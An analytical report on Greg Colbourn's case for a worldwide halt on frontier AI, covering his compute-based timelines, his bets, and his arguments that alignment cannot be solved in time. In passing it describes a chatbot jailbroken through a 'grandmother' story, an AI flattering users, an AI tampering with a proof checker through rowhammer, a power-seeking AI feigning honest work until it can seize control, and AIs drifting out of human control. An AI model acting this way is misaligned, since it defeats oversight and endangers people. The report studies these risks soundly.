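# Greg Colbourn's case that short AI timelines make a global halt the priority

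## Who is Greg Colbourn, and what does he want halted?

Greg Colbourn is a UK-based investor and former 3D-printing entrepreneur who founded the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR), a charity in Blackpool, England. Since spring 2023 he has argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, is too close for anyone to learn how to control it in time. He concludes that money and effort should go into winning a worldwide ban on developing more capable AI.

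CEEALAR began in 2018 as the EA Hotel. Colbourn, who had made money from cryptocurrency, bought a 17-bedroom hotel for £130,000 to house people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Guests could live there free for up to two years while they studied or did research. He thought this might cost as little as £5,700 per person a year. He stepped down as executive director in July 2025 but remained one of three trustees, according to CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24*, which the trustees approved that August.

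Most of his case appears on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in posts and the long comment threads under them. He no longer considers himself a member of the movement, and he told forum readers that his X biography now reads "Ex-EA (left over EA's anti-Pause, pro-Anthropic stance)". He regards Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as the leader of a race that endangers everyone, and he thinks funders of AI safety give far too little to campaigns for a pause.

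Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than any human or human organisation. Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Timelines are estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. p(doom|AGI) is the probability of catastrophe if somebody builds AGI, and by catastrophe Colbourn means human extinction. He has called his proposal a moratorium, a pause and a stop. In this report, "global halt" refers to all three and means a worldwide, open-ended ban on developing more capable frontier AI.

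### From recruiting geniuses to calling for a ban

In November 2022 Colbourn was about to publish a quite different plan, a fellowship that would hire people of Fields medallist calibre to work on alignment (Colbourn, 2023, *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*). He suggested paying $5 million for a year's work and was willing to go as high as $1 billion. A panel of leading alignment researchers would choose the people it most wanted, the candidates would attend a two-week retreat, and those who took to the problem would stay on.

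Colbourn wanted to fund individuals because he thought a lone genius might solve alignment, unlike climate change. Only a small group of experts would have to accept the proof, and only one system, the first AGI, would have to implement it. The other half of the problem was global regulation or a moratorium, which he remarked in passing "seems harder". He also quoted a blunt objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, that famous prize-winners would not know where the real difficulties lay and that funders could not tell their good work from their bad. Colbourn answered that somebody should at least run the experiment, and he offered a significant part of his own wealth towards it.

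Then FTX collapsed. The cryptocurrency exchange had been a major source of EA money, and talk of spending on this scale now looked inappropriate. By the time Colbourn released the document, on 30 March 2023, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. He added a note at the top saying that it was now too late for such a plan to be the best option and that the priority was a global moratorium. He left the old ranking in the main text unchanged, and he still hoped that someone would take up the fellowship.

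Colbourn changed his priority mostly because his estimate of the time left had shrunk. He now preferred a moratorium, which was harder to achieve but might buy time, to a slow plan with a chance of success. He did not argue in the note that a moratorium had become easy, but he welcomed two signs of support for one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had asked in an open letter for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, and Yudkowsky had urged governments in a *TIME* article to shut down frontier development altogether.

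On 2 May 2023 Colbourn posted "AGI rising", a self-described alarmist call for an immediate global moratorium, and a companion piece on why he thought doom was the default outcome. In July he invited people who wanted to work on a moratorium to apply to CEEALAR. The fullest statement of the case followed on 12 October.

### The argument

Colbourn (2023), in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, does not number his premises, but the case comes down to four of them and a conclusion:

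1. AGI is near. (In October 2023 he put it zero to five years away.)
2. AGI built under present conditions will probably kill everyone. (He put the chance at about 90%.)
3. Alignment research cannot finish first.
4. A global halt is achievable enough to be worth attempting.
5. Money, careers and public effort should therefore go to winning one.

The first and third premises depend on each other. If AGI were fifty years away, researchers might well have time to align it, and the case for dropping other work would weaken even if an unaligned AGI were certain to be fatal.

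Much also depends on what counts as AGI. In July 2023 Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and co-chief executive of the research group Rethink Priorities, took questions on the forum. Wildeford (2023), in *AMA*, said he found the term AGI unclear and preferred to forecast "minimal menace" AI, the researcher Caroline Jeanmaire's name for a system able to cause an existential catastrophe on its own. Colbourn replied that this was a good definition of AGI for their purposes. It makes the second premise easier to defend, since it assumes the AI could cause a catastrophe and leaves open only whether it would. But it makes the first premise harder to defend, because an AI could match people at most office work and still be unable to cause human extinction.

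Colbourn opened the October post by asserting that people who argue against a halt either have long timelines or think doom unlikely. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, fit neither description. In a reply the next day, he put his probability of doom at around 80% and took short timelines seriously, yet he considered global stops "basically unworkable". So someone can largely accept the first two premises and still reject the fourth.

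Colbourn supports the fourth premise with precedents: treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the ban on ozone-destroying CFCs, and the taboo on human reproductive cloning. In May he had also said that few firms make the relevant chips or own the biggest data centres, so regulators would have few companies to oversee. He has argued that a loud campaign would slow the race somewhat even if it produced no treaty. Wildeford partly agreed with this last point. He guessed that a global moratorium was politically infeasible, but thought that demanding one might draw attention to AI safety and make more modest requests look reasonable. Colbourn needs a much stronger claim, because if the first three premises are right, a campaign that only helps other policies would not save anyone.

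The October post also makes a second argument for the halt, which does not depend on a 90% chance of doom. Colbourn pointed out that a 10% chance means about a billion expected deaths, and that no company has a democratic mandate to take that gamble for everyone. In a comment on the post, John Halstead thought the argument would still hold at 1% and advised Colbourn to use that figure because it would put fewer people off, but Colbourn preferred to say what he believed.

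### What the halt would involve

Colbourn's demand changed considerably over those five months. In May he wanted a global pause on AGI development and on training any model larger than GPT-4, and possibly a return to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Enforced limits on computing power and data would then keep out anything stronger than GPT-3 until developers could make it "100% aligned", by which he meant that no cleverly worded prompt could make it behave undesirably. The GPT-3 limit does not match the GPT-4 one, since it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale. He wanted the United Nations Security Council to back the plan and more than 100 million people to demand it.

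By July, in his exchange with Wildeford, Colbourn had changed his condition for lifting the halt to a global consensus on a solution to alignment, perhaps with a worldwide referendum as well. In October he no longer called for a rollback or named a model as the ceiling, and asked instead for a stop to frontier AI development. His draft had said "indefinite global pause", but he changed this after reading the blogger Scott Alexander's classification of positions in the pause debate, which had a separate category for stopping and then restarting once it is safe.

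The halt in the October version can end in two ways. Nearly all experts might come to agree that more capable AI would not threaten human survival, or the world's population might vote to go ahead. Colbourn says voters could do so even if experts still put the risk at 1% or 10%, because they wanted AGI to solve some other problem or found the odds acceptable. He also says that ideally the expert consensus would itself go to a referendum, so it is not quite clear whether he would accept either condition alone or require both. He wanted the original treaty to contain the procedure for deciding. In either case, developers would scale up again in small steps, testing as they went.

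Dropping the rollback made the proposal less disruptive. The new condition for ending the halt could at least be met, whereas no neural network was likely to pass the old test of zero bad outputs under any prompt. But Colbourn had not lowered his own standard of safety. In October he held that protection against superintelligence must be watertight, and he allowed that this might be impossible. If it was, the experts' condition would never be met. He was comfortable with that, and suggested that humanity might do better never to build AGI, since narrower AI and ordinary science could deliver the cures and the wealth more slowly.

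Colbourn thought a halt could begin locally, partially or temporarily, under existing law, as long as the goal remained a global, open-ended halt. He rejected plans to halt only after a trigger, including responsible scaling policies, under which a developer makes further scaling conditional on safety measures determined by tests for dangerous capabilities. He thought the danger was already clear enough and that nobody could count on recognizing the last safe moment to stop.

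To explain how a halt could be enforced, Colbourn compared graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to uranium, and large clusters of them to enriched uranium. Inspectors can watch the large clusters closely without policing every household. He would also control hardware research and build restrictions into computers. Above all, he hoped for a taboo like the one on cloning people. Chris Leong, who organises AI safety groups in Australia and New Zealand, doubted that anyone could create one within a very few years. Colbourn answered that on short timelines the taboo would not be needed yet, because only the leading companies and their giant data centres could build AGI. It would matter later, once cheaper hardware let more people build it. In more recent comments, Colbourn asks for an international ban and taboo on ASI, a later stage of the technology than "frontier AI development".

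### Compute overhang

Besides doubting a moratorium's chances, Wildeford feared that it would make sudden, hard-to-control progress more likely when it ended. During a halt, chip makers keep improving their products and researchers keep finding better algorithms, but nobody may use either to train a stronger model. This unused capacity is called a compute overhang. When the ban lifts, a company could leap well past the last permitted model in a single training run, without the intermediate models in which people might have noticed problems.

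Colbourn used an estimate that better algorithms multiply the value of a given amount of computing power by 2.5 every year. At that rate, the value would grow nearly a hundredfold over a five-year halt, not counting any new chips, although a ban that discouraged research would presumably slow this growth.

Colbourn told Wildeford the next day that he did not think this objection defeated the proposal, since the halt would lift only once there was a consensus about alignment. In October he added that governments with strict limits on computing power and data would raise them gradually rather than abolish them overnight. That answers the objection if the halt ends by agreement, but it helps much less if the halt breaks down because one large country leaves or a clandestine project gets ahead. The size of the overhang would then matter a great deal, and only his further proposal, to restrain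 hardware development as well, applies to that case.

Robi Rahman challenged the same weak point in the comments. Rahman wrote that if companies stopped for 40 years while hardware kept improving, anyone could get rich by training an AGI on a gaming laptop, whereas hardly anybody profits from cloning people. Colbourn replied that nobody would get rich from AGI, because its makers would lose control of it first. This may be true, but it deters only people who believe it, and the scenario assumes that the person with the laptop does not.

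### How long is open-ended?

A forum user called riceissa accepted most of the October post, including the short timelines and the high risk, but objected to how Colbourn argued for the halt. Colbourn had compared building AGI now to running red lights to reach a holiday a few minutes early. riceissa replied that the people accepting the delay are alive today, while those who reach the holiday might live millions of years from now if alignment is as hard as some researchers believe. Someone alive today could face a choice between building AGI now, with a 10% chance of utopia in their lifetime and a 90% chance of extinction, and halting, with near-certain death from old age but a good future for their descendants. riceissa suspected that many people would take the gamble, and thought campaigners were not being honest with them about what a halt would require them to give up.

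Another commenter, titotal, objected that utopia and extinction were both unlikely and that most of the probability lay between them. riceissa admitted to simplifying but did not concede that most of the probability lay in the middle.

Colbourn replied by proposing a third option, a pause of "a few years or a decade" to let alignment catch up. He also cited the longevity researcher David Sinclair and said he expected medicine to defeat ageing within about a decade without AGI. He therefore thought that people who waited would not lose their chance of a much longer life.

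The first reply describes a different policy from the one in his post. A halt that ends only when nearly every expert is satisfied has no set end date, and he had raised the possibility that the experts might never be satisfied.

The second depends on how likely doom is. Suppose a person cares only about living a very long time, and that AGI would provide this if it went well, as riceissa assumes. At Colbourn's own 90% chance of doom, going ahead offers that person a 10% chance, so a long halt is the better bet if ageing research has more than a 10% chance of succeeding in time, which is not an outlandish belief. But Colbourn also said the argument "easily goes through" even if the chance of doom were only 1% to 10%. At those figures, going ahead offers a 90% to 99% chance, and ageing research would need at least that chance of succeeding in time. Nothing he cited comes close to supporting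 that confidence. If he adopted the lower estimate of doom that Halstead urged on him for the sake of persuasion, he would therefore lose this reply.

Colbourn's design for the halt allows a better answer to the charge of dishonesty than either of the two he gave. If people understood that the halt might last beyond their lifetimes and still preferred to gamble, they could vote to end it. That would leave the decision with the people whose lives are at stake, provided that he lets a popular vote end the halt without waiting for the experts.

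## How soon does he expect AGI, and how have his forecasts fared?

Colbourn expects AGI soon mainly because developers have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use to train their best models. In October 2023 he thought AGI was probably "in the post" and would arrive in two to five years, since developers needed little more than money for chips and data.

### The compute projection

Colbourn's measure is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, effective compute doubles without any new hardware. He took his growth rates from the research institute Epoch AI. Training compute was growing by a factor of 4.2 a year and better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.5, for a combined factor of 10.5 a year. He started from 10²⁵ operations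 for GPT-4 in 2022. At that rate, effective compute grows about 1,160-fold in three years and 1.3 million-fold in six, so his rounded figures of 10²⁸ for 2025 and 10³¹ for 2028 are correct.

He wrote that this range was "probably AGI", meaning near-perfect performance on human-level tasks. The two ends match estimates by Ajeya Cotra, who had tried to infer from biology how much computation AGI would need. Her figure was about 10²⁸ operations if training takes as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, and about 10³¹ if it means training a brain-sized network on tasks with quick feedback. Her report also considered hypotheses that require far more. Colbourn also relied on an extrapolation of scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but a model could do very well on it without being able to do every intellectual task a person can. John Halstead pointed out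 in the comments that most surveyed researchers in language processing doubted that scaling would be enough to reach AGI. Colbourn replied that the survey dated from 2022, before GPT-4, and predicted that a new one would show much more agreement.

Colbourn's projection of raw training compute has held up well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, slightly faster than the 4.2-fold growth Colbourn assumed. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ operations. Colbourn's growth rate alone gives 7.4×10²⁶ for that year. For 2026 it gives 3.1×10²⁷, while *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong essay, estimates 1.3×10²⁷ for a frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. His figures were therefore too high by a factor of about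 two, which is less than a year's growth.

Colbourn's forecasts about specific companies were less accurate. He repeated a claim by the start-up Inflection that it would train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute within 18 months, but Epoch AI estimates that Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5 each used about half as much compute as GPT-4. He also thought Google might well have a cluster by 2025 that could perform 10²⁸ operations in four months. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives a monthly figure for the world's largest site in December 2025 that works out to about 1.7×10²⁷ operations over four months, a sixth of Colbourn's figure. Lee expects a Microsoft site to exceed Colbourn's figure by the end of 2027.

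The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. In February 2026 Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guessed that better software multiplies the value of training compute by about 10 every year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Compounded over several years, Colbourn's rate of 2.5 puts the estimated 2026 model at about 5×10²⁸ effective operations, near the bottom of his AGI range, while Ho's rate of 10 puts it at about 10³¹, the top. If Ho's guess is right, developers have already crossed the whole range in which Colbourn expected AGI, and Colbourn set the threshold too low.

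Multiplying the two rates is also a problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, and they traced much of the gap to methods that help more as training runs get bigger. So if growth in training compute slows, measured algorithmic progress will probably slow too.

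Colbourn argued that developers who ran out of text could turn to YouTube, billions of phone cameras, synthetic data (training material that AI generates) and narrow AI systems that could supply examples of skilled work. People also learn from far less data than models do, and he cited an Epoch estimate of only a 20% chance that a shortage would significantly slow scaling by 2040. One forum reader had already doubted, in May, that recordings of phone calls would teach a model to write code. That doubt was fair for the cameras and microphones, but synthetic data has turned out to matter a great deal. Ho thinks better data, much of it synthetic, may account for most recent software progress. The shortage could still cause trouble, since *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the 2028 frontier model will have 4.5 times less data than it needs.

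### Months, weeks and five years

In May 2023 Colbourn warned that people might have only "a matter of months" to impose global limits on compute and data if they wanted a strong chance of survival. Governments imposed no such limits, and three and a half years later humanity has survived. I would count this forecast as failed, because Colbourn was still asking for a treaty in January 2026, which makes little sense unless the time to act lasted far longer than he had feared. A defender could argue that everyone has been lucky, since he was giving a deadline for action rather than a date for extinction.

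He also described how the end might come. People would combine the model after GPT-4 with planning software and plugins and use it to build a better one, perhaps within weeks. That model would produce its successor in days, and the next would need only hours. This has not happened with the models he had in mind. OpenAI took more than three years to get from GPT-4 to GPT-6.

It could still happen with a later model. Ho explains that the outcome depends on the returns to software research, which measure how much software progress extra research effort produces. If this number is above 1, each round of self-improvement comes faster than the last, and if it is below 1, the process dies out. Published estimates fall both above and below 1. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists two relevant findings from July 2026. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about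 8% of working days, up from 2% a year earlier, which looks like help from AI. But Phil Trammell argued that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining it might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

Both sides can cite Google DeepMind. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. AI may well be contributing more to each new model without making the overall pace much faster. Neither statement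 describes a pace close to a new generation every few weeks.

In October 2023, Colbourn forecast AGI in zero to five years, so the forecast remains open until October 2028. He gave no probability. A commenter called Jason noted that the forecast could express anything from 51% confidence to certainty, so even if it missed, readers could not tell how wrong Colbourn had been.

### The 10% deadline

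Colbourn (2026) argued in *AI Risk timelines* that, because AGI could kill everyone, protection should be in place by the time there is a 10% chance that it exists, which he put at 2026. He thought it was wrong to plan around the median that people usually quote, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not. He had already proposed the 10% rule in *AGI x-risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2022) as the deadline for solving alignment, and in 2026 he made it the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligence.

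Planning for an early date is sensible when nobody can undo the disaster. But how early depends on how likely AGI is to be fatal, which the rule doesn't include. Colbourn puts that likelihood at 90%, so a 10% chance of AGI means a 9% chance of extinction. In a comment on the 2026 post, Marcus Abramovitch put both probabilities below 10%, which makes the risk for the year less than 1%. Abramovitch still considered AI risk among the most important things to work on.

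The 10% came from an aggregate of forecasts on Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, sites where people predict or bet on events. The aggregate's 80% interval started in 2027, leaving about a 10% chance of an earlier date. Colbourn accepted that 2027 might be the better date but said it would make things only slightly less urgent. In 2022, Stefan Schubert had objected that an estimate of more than 10% within 14 years did not support Colbourn's claim of 10% within ten. Colbourn agreed that the ten-year figure was perhaps 6 or 7% but said this would hardly change what he did. He seems to care less about the exact threshold than his titles suggest.

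If 2026 ends without AGI, that will not refute Colbourn, because he gave that outcome a 90% chance. Someone could put the chance of AGI at 10% every year and still have roughly an even chance of seeing none after six or seven years. The rule also produces a new deadline whenever forecasters move their dates.

A user called fergusq raised the more serious problem that the forecasts are not about dangerous AI. One Metaculus question asks when a single system will pass a version of the Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A harder one adds a tougher Turing test, programming problems and assembling a model car, but a system could do all of this without threatening anyone.

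Colbourn replied that he had left out a step, in which an AGI could automate AI research and so lead to superintelligence, which would be the lethal system. He also thought that a single system able to pass all the tests would have to be general. fergusq answered that a developer could train an existing model such as GPT-5 on just those tasks, and it could pass while remaining poor at others. Colbourn accepted the point but said nobody seemed to be doing this. He agreed that the ability to do AI research as well as top company staff would be more relevant, but worried that by the time a system proved it could, it might be too late to stop it. That is a reason not to wait for proof, but forecasters could still estimate the date in advance, as fergusq recommended, and Colbourn's 10% is not such an estimate.

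The Metaculus dates vary a lot with the definition of AGI. The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), had a median of 11 December 2026 with 1,554 participants, which later moved to 17 October 2027 with about 1,700. The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, stood at September 2032 in March 2026.

### The bets

Colbourn has also bet money on his views. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to prefer animal welfare charities to AI safety, described the larger bet in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn or his heirs must pay Grilo, or a charity Grilo chooses, €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028.

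Ignoring discounting, Colbourn breaks even on the bet if the chance of extinction is 50%, because a 50% chance of paying €20,000 has an expected cost of €10,000, the amount he received up front. If he has to pay, he will in effect have borrowed that money for 3.67 years at about 21% a year above inflation. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million and was mainly worried that he might not be paid.

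Several people told Colbourn that an ordinary loan would be cheaper than the bet. Ryan Greenblatt observed that nobody has to repay a loan if everyone is dead, so every loan is already a bet of this kind. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him without a stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. Even at 15%, he would owe only about €16,700 at the end, so his critics were right that a loan would be cheaper.

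He answered mainly that he wanted to show how serious he was, which a loan would not do. He also thought €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much in 2028. These are reasonable motives, but they make the bet weaker evidence of his beliefs, because someone who values the publicity might accept it even if they put the chance of extinction well below 50%. He said he had made an exception on the date to get the bet agreed, and would have been more comfortable with five years.

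In the same discussion Colbourn called the world "maybe 60% doomed". This is lower than his 90% because the 90% assumes that somebody builds AGI. If the danger comes almost entirely from AGI, an overall 60% implies about a two-in-three chance that somebody builds it, leaving a third for a successful halt or some other obstacle. He also put the chance of never having to repay Grilo at about 50%, which would require at least a 56% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. That is hard to reconcile with a 10% chance in 2026, unless he thought AGI was far more likely to arrive in 2027. Either his timelines had lengthened since 2024 or he was quoting a crowd more cautious than he was.

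Colbourn had wanted to bet against someone who dismissed the whole danger, and in 2026 he did so with Bryan Caplan, an economist who scoffs at AI-driven extinction. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250, and that Colbourn will pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan made a similar bet with Yudkowsky in 2017, but this one would double his money in less than four years instead of twelve. Colbourn had once offered to stake far more, $250,000. Both the bet and the earlier offer concern extinction, so Colbourn would also lose if AGI arrived on time and proved harmless.

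### Other forecasts in 2026

Most specialists who worry about AI expect AGI later than Colbourn does. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median dates were 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for a 50% chance. Only 22% gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2030. Some said that including manual jobs had made their dates later, in one case by one to three years, but even with that adjustment the typical respondent's date would still fall after Colbourn's window.

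Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow, which is some reason to distrust late dates for AGI. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Colbourn was right to expect fast progress when many others did not. But Todd scored forecasts of things like benchmark results and company revenue, and Colbourn's claims about months and weeks were still much too early.

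Ege Erdil, a researcher with longer timelines, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a November debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. This second forecast is about the kind of system Colbourn fears, so fergusq's objection does not apply to it. By Colbourn's rule, the deadline for prevention falls before 2029 even on Erdil's numbers.

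## Why does he think alignment research cannot finish in time?

Short timelines would be less alarming if alignment researchers had nearly finished their work. Colbourn thinks they are nowhere near it. In his companion piece of May 2023, *P(doom|AGI) is high*, he named four unsolved problems and argued that progress on one or two of them would leave the rest just as dangerous:

- Outer alignment means giving an AI the right goal in training. If a developer rewards a chatbot for answers that users rate highly, it may learn to flatter them.
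- Inner alignment means getting the AI to adopt the goal that its training rewards. Suppose a game-playing AI always finds a coin at the right-hand end of the level. It may learn to run right, and keep running right after the designers move the coin.
- Misuse means people using an obedient AI to do harm. Colbourn's example is a trick from 2023, in which users got a chatbot to explain how to make napalm by asking for it as a grandmother's bedtime story.
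- Coordination covers what can go wrong when many developers, governments or AIs compete. A company might know how to make its system safe and skip the work because a rival is about to launch.

Competition could be fatal even if the AIs were almost perfectly aligned. Colbourn (2023), *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, is a forum thread asking optimists what they expected to go right. In that thread, he later quoted a scenario by forum user Matthew Barnett in which people retire and hand real power to AIs that are happy to serve them. The AIs' values then drift under competitive and cultural pressure until the AIs stop listening to people. Barnett thought this was less than 50% likely, mainly because people could use AI to see it coming.

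### Why the solutions have to be perfect

Colbourn's next premise is that the solutions must be "totally watertight", and in the limit of superintelligence, perfect. An AI far more capable than its overseers would find any flaw they had missed. So he was unimpressed when OpenAI announced a 29% improvement in alignment for GPT-4. In October he made the same complaint about a technique that stopped about 90% of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), because a terrorist could just try ten times. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 65%.

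This is a good argument about misuse, where somebody is looking for the gap, but it applies less clearly to the AI's own goals. One commenter on the May post thought developers might train AIs that mostly do not treat people as adversaries. Colbourn answered that he was thinking of something more like a very powerful computer virus, which bears no malice and seeps through every hole. But a virus spreads because someone wrote it to spread, so in making this comparison Colbourn assumes the dangerous tendency that the commenter was questioning.

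Colbourn also considered the objection that parents pass on their values imperfectly and humanity still survives. He replied that no generation has had as large an advantage in power over the one before it as AI would have over humans, that fast-thinking AIs would have far more subjective time in which accidents could happen, and that the first superintelligence might take control of everything. He conceded that an AI with slightly wrong values might leave people the Earth and keep the rest of the universe. He counts that as a catastrophe too, but it would not be extinction, which is what his 90% is supposed to estimate.

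### How four problems could add up to 90%

Colbourn does not estimate the chance of solving each problem. As an illustration, suppose that the four problems are independent and that researchers have an 80% chance of solving each one in time. Their chance of solving all four is then 0.8⁴, or 41%. If any single failure is fatal, the chance of doom is 59%. For the chance of doom to reach 90%, the chance of solving each problem has to fall to about 56%, so someone can think each problem will probably be solved and still think doom is likely.

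The 41% figure assumes that the four problems are independent. If one breakthrough would solve all four, and has an 80% chance of arriving, then the chance of complete success is 80%. The real chance is probably between the two. For example, a reliable way to read a model's goals would help with both inner and outer alignment, but would do little to stop companies racing each other.

The result also changes if people can survive some failures. If each failure is fatal only half the time, the chance of doom falls from 59% to 34% when each problem has an 80% chance of being solved, and from 90% to 63% when each has a 56% chance.

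Colbourn is more pessimistic than the 56% figure suggests. He attributes nearly all of the remaining 10% to exotic possibilities, such as our living in a simulation or an AI discovering moral truths for itself. If ordinary research accounts for one of those ten percentage points, its chance of solving each of the four independent problems is only about 32%. He also takes seriously the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that a lesser intelligence cannot control a greater one indefinitely, in which case the chance would be zero.

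### The argument in the comments

Colbourn's main critic under the May post was Violet Hour, a forum user interested in how people in EA form their beliefs. Violet Hour said Colbourn had not shown that any of the four failures would be enough on its own. To do so, he would have to suppose, for each one, that researchers had solved the other three problems, and then explain why the remaining one would still probably lead to doom.

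Colbourn suggested it was obvious that nobody was close to solving any of the four problems, and told Violet Hour that a critic would need to defeat them all. This does not answer the objection, because a problem can be unsolved without being fatal, as jailbreaks were in 2023. His explanation was that models were safe only because they were weak. That is plausible, but he still needed to say how each failure would become deadly as models got stronger.

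The two also argued about who bears the burden of proof. Violet Hour pointed to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which lists the conditions for an AI catastrophe and multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith and many of the report's reviewers put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or less. Colbourn objected that they were assuming safety by default and then listing what had to go wrong, and he wanted them to justify that assumption. Violet Hour answered that Colbourn was assuming doom by default and needed to justify that too.

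Listing the conditions for doom or the conditions for survival cannot settle how likely doom is, because with middling probabilities the answer depends on which list is used. If four independent conditions each have a 56% chance of being met, the chance of doom is 10% if all four are required for doom and 90% if all four are required for survival.

Violet Hour questioned a similar argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had named three conditions, each enough to doom humanity by 2070. Violet Hour asked why one of them, having less than 20 years to prepare for AGI, should be fatal if alignment turned out to be fairly easy and competent people were working on it. Without defending the 20-year version, Colbourn replied that there might be only two years left and asked for the same argument with 2 in place of 20.

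Another commenter accepted that a powerful misaligned AI would exploit any flaw, but doubted that imperfect training must produce such an AI. Colbourn said that every AI starts out misaligned and that the target is a tiny part of a vast space of possible goals. The commenter replied that developers are aiming at the target rather than picking at random, and that early systems are too weak for their misalignment to be fatal. Colbourn answered that developers must get it right on the first try with an AI that could take over, and that six months of effort had not made GPT-4 reliable. This argument is better than the demand for perfection because it requires only that the first serious mistake be irreversible.

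titotal thought Colbourn was underrating how hard it is to conquer the world, especially for an AI whose "brain" is open to its enemies throughout its plotting. Colbourn said that developers could barely interpret what they saw in there. He added that roughly human-level hackers, copied a million times and sped up a million times, could destroy civilisation without being anything like omnipotent.

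Colbourn had offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the chance of doom given AGI is 10% or less, and was still advertising the bounty in October. Violet Hour called this an isolated demand for rigour, because nobody had a detailed technical argument for a figure above 10% either. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, similarly argued in April 2024 that both sides had only "vague intuitions". One side's intuition was that any small flaw would lead to doom, and the other's was that AIs would be helpful and would find it difficult to collude. Colbourn believed he should be able to formalise his intuitions. Ngo replied that nobody had come close, and that the most obvious explanation was that they couldn't.

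If Ngo is right, neither a 90% risk nor a 1% risk is well supported. John Halstead's advice to argue from a 1% risk would avoid this problem, and he suggested that Colbourn could give his own estimate alongside it. Halstead also cited surveys in which AI researchers put the risk from rogue AI at 5% and professional forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Such figures might still justify a halt, but Colbourn would have to give up his third premise, because a 1% risk means that alignment research will almost certainly either succeed in time or turn out not to matter.

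### Getting AI to do the work

A more direct reply to the claim that time is too short is that AI systems could do much of the alignment research themselves, so far more than two years' worth of work might get done in two years. If AI made research ten times faster, as much could be done in Colbourn's two years as in Violet Hour's 20.

Colbourn objected that this plan needs a sufficiently aligned AI to start with, and that using one AI to align the next leads to an "infinite, error-prone, regress". If the first AI is subtly unreliable, its mistakes carry over into the methods for aligning its successor. He also doubted that formal checking would help. The physicist Max Tegmark had proposed running a superintelligent AI's plans through a proof checker. Colbourn asked what would stop the AI from tampering with the checker's output, for instance through rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in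 a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

A commenter suggested that the first AI assistants might not need to be aligned, because an AI that wanted power might do honest work while it was too weak to seize it. Colbourn asked how anyone could trust its output, or know that an AI rewarded for finding bugs had found them all. The commenter agreed that the situation would be frightening and claimed only that people might survive it.

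The regress is a real danger, but it does not make failure nearly certain. People can check the early work, and errors build up only if each round adds more than the checkers remove. Even if every handover from one AI to the next had a 5% chance of going fatally wrong, all ten of ten handovers would go well about 60% of the time. Colbourn needs his perfection premise again to get from 60% down to 10%.

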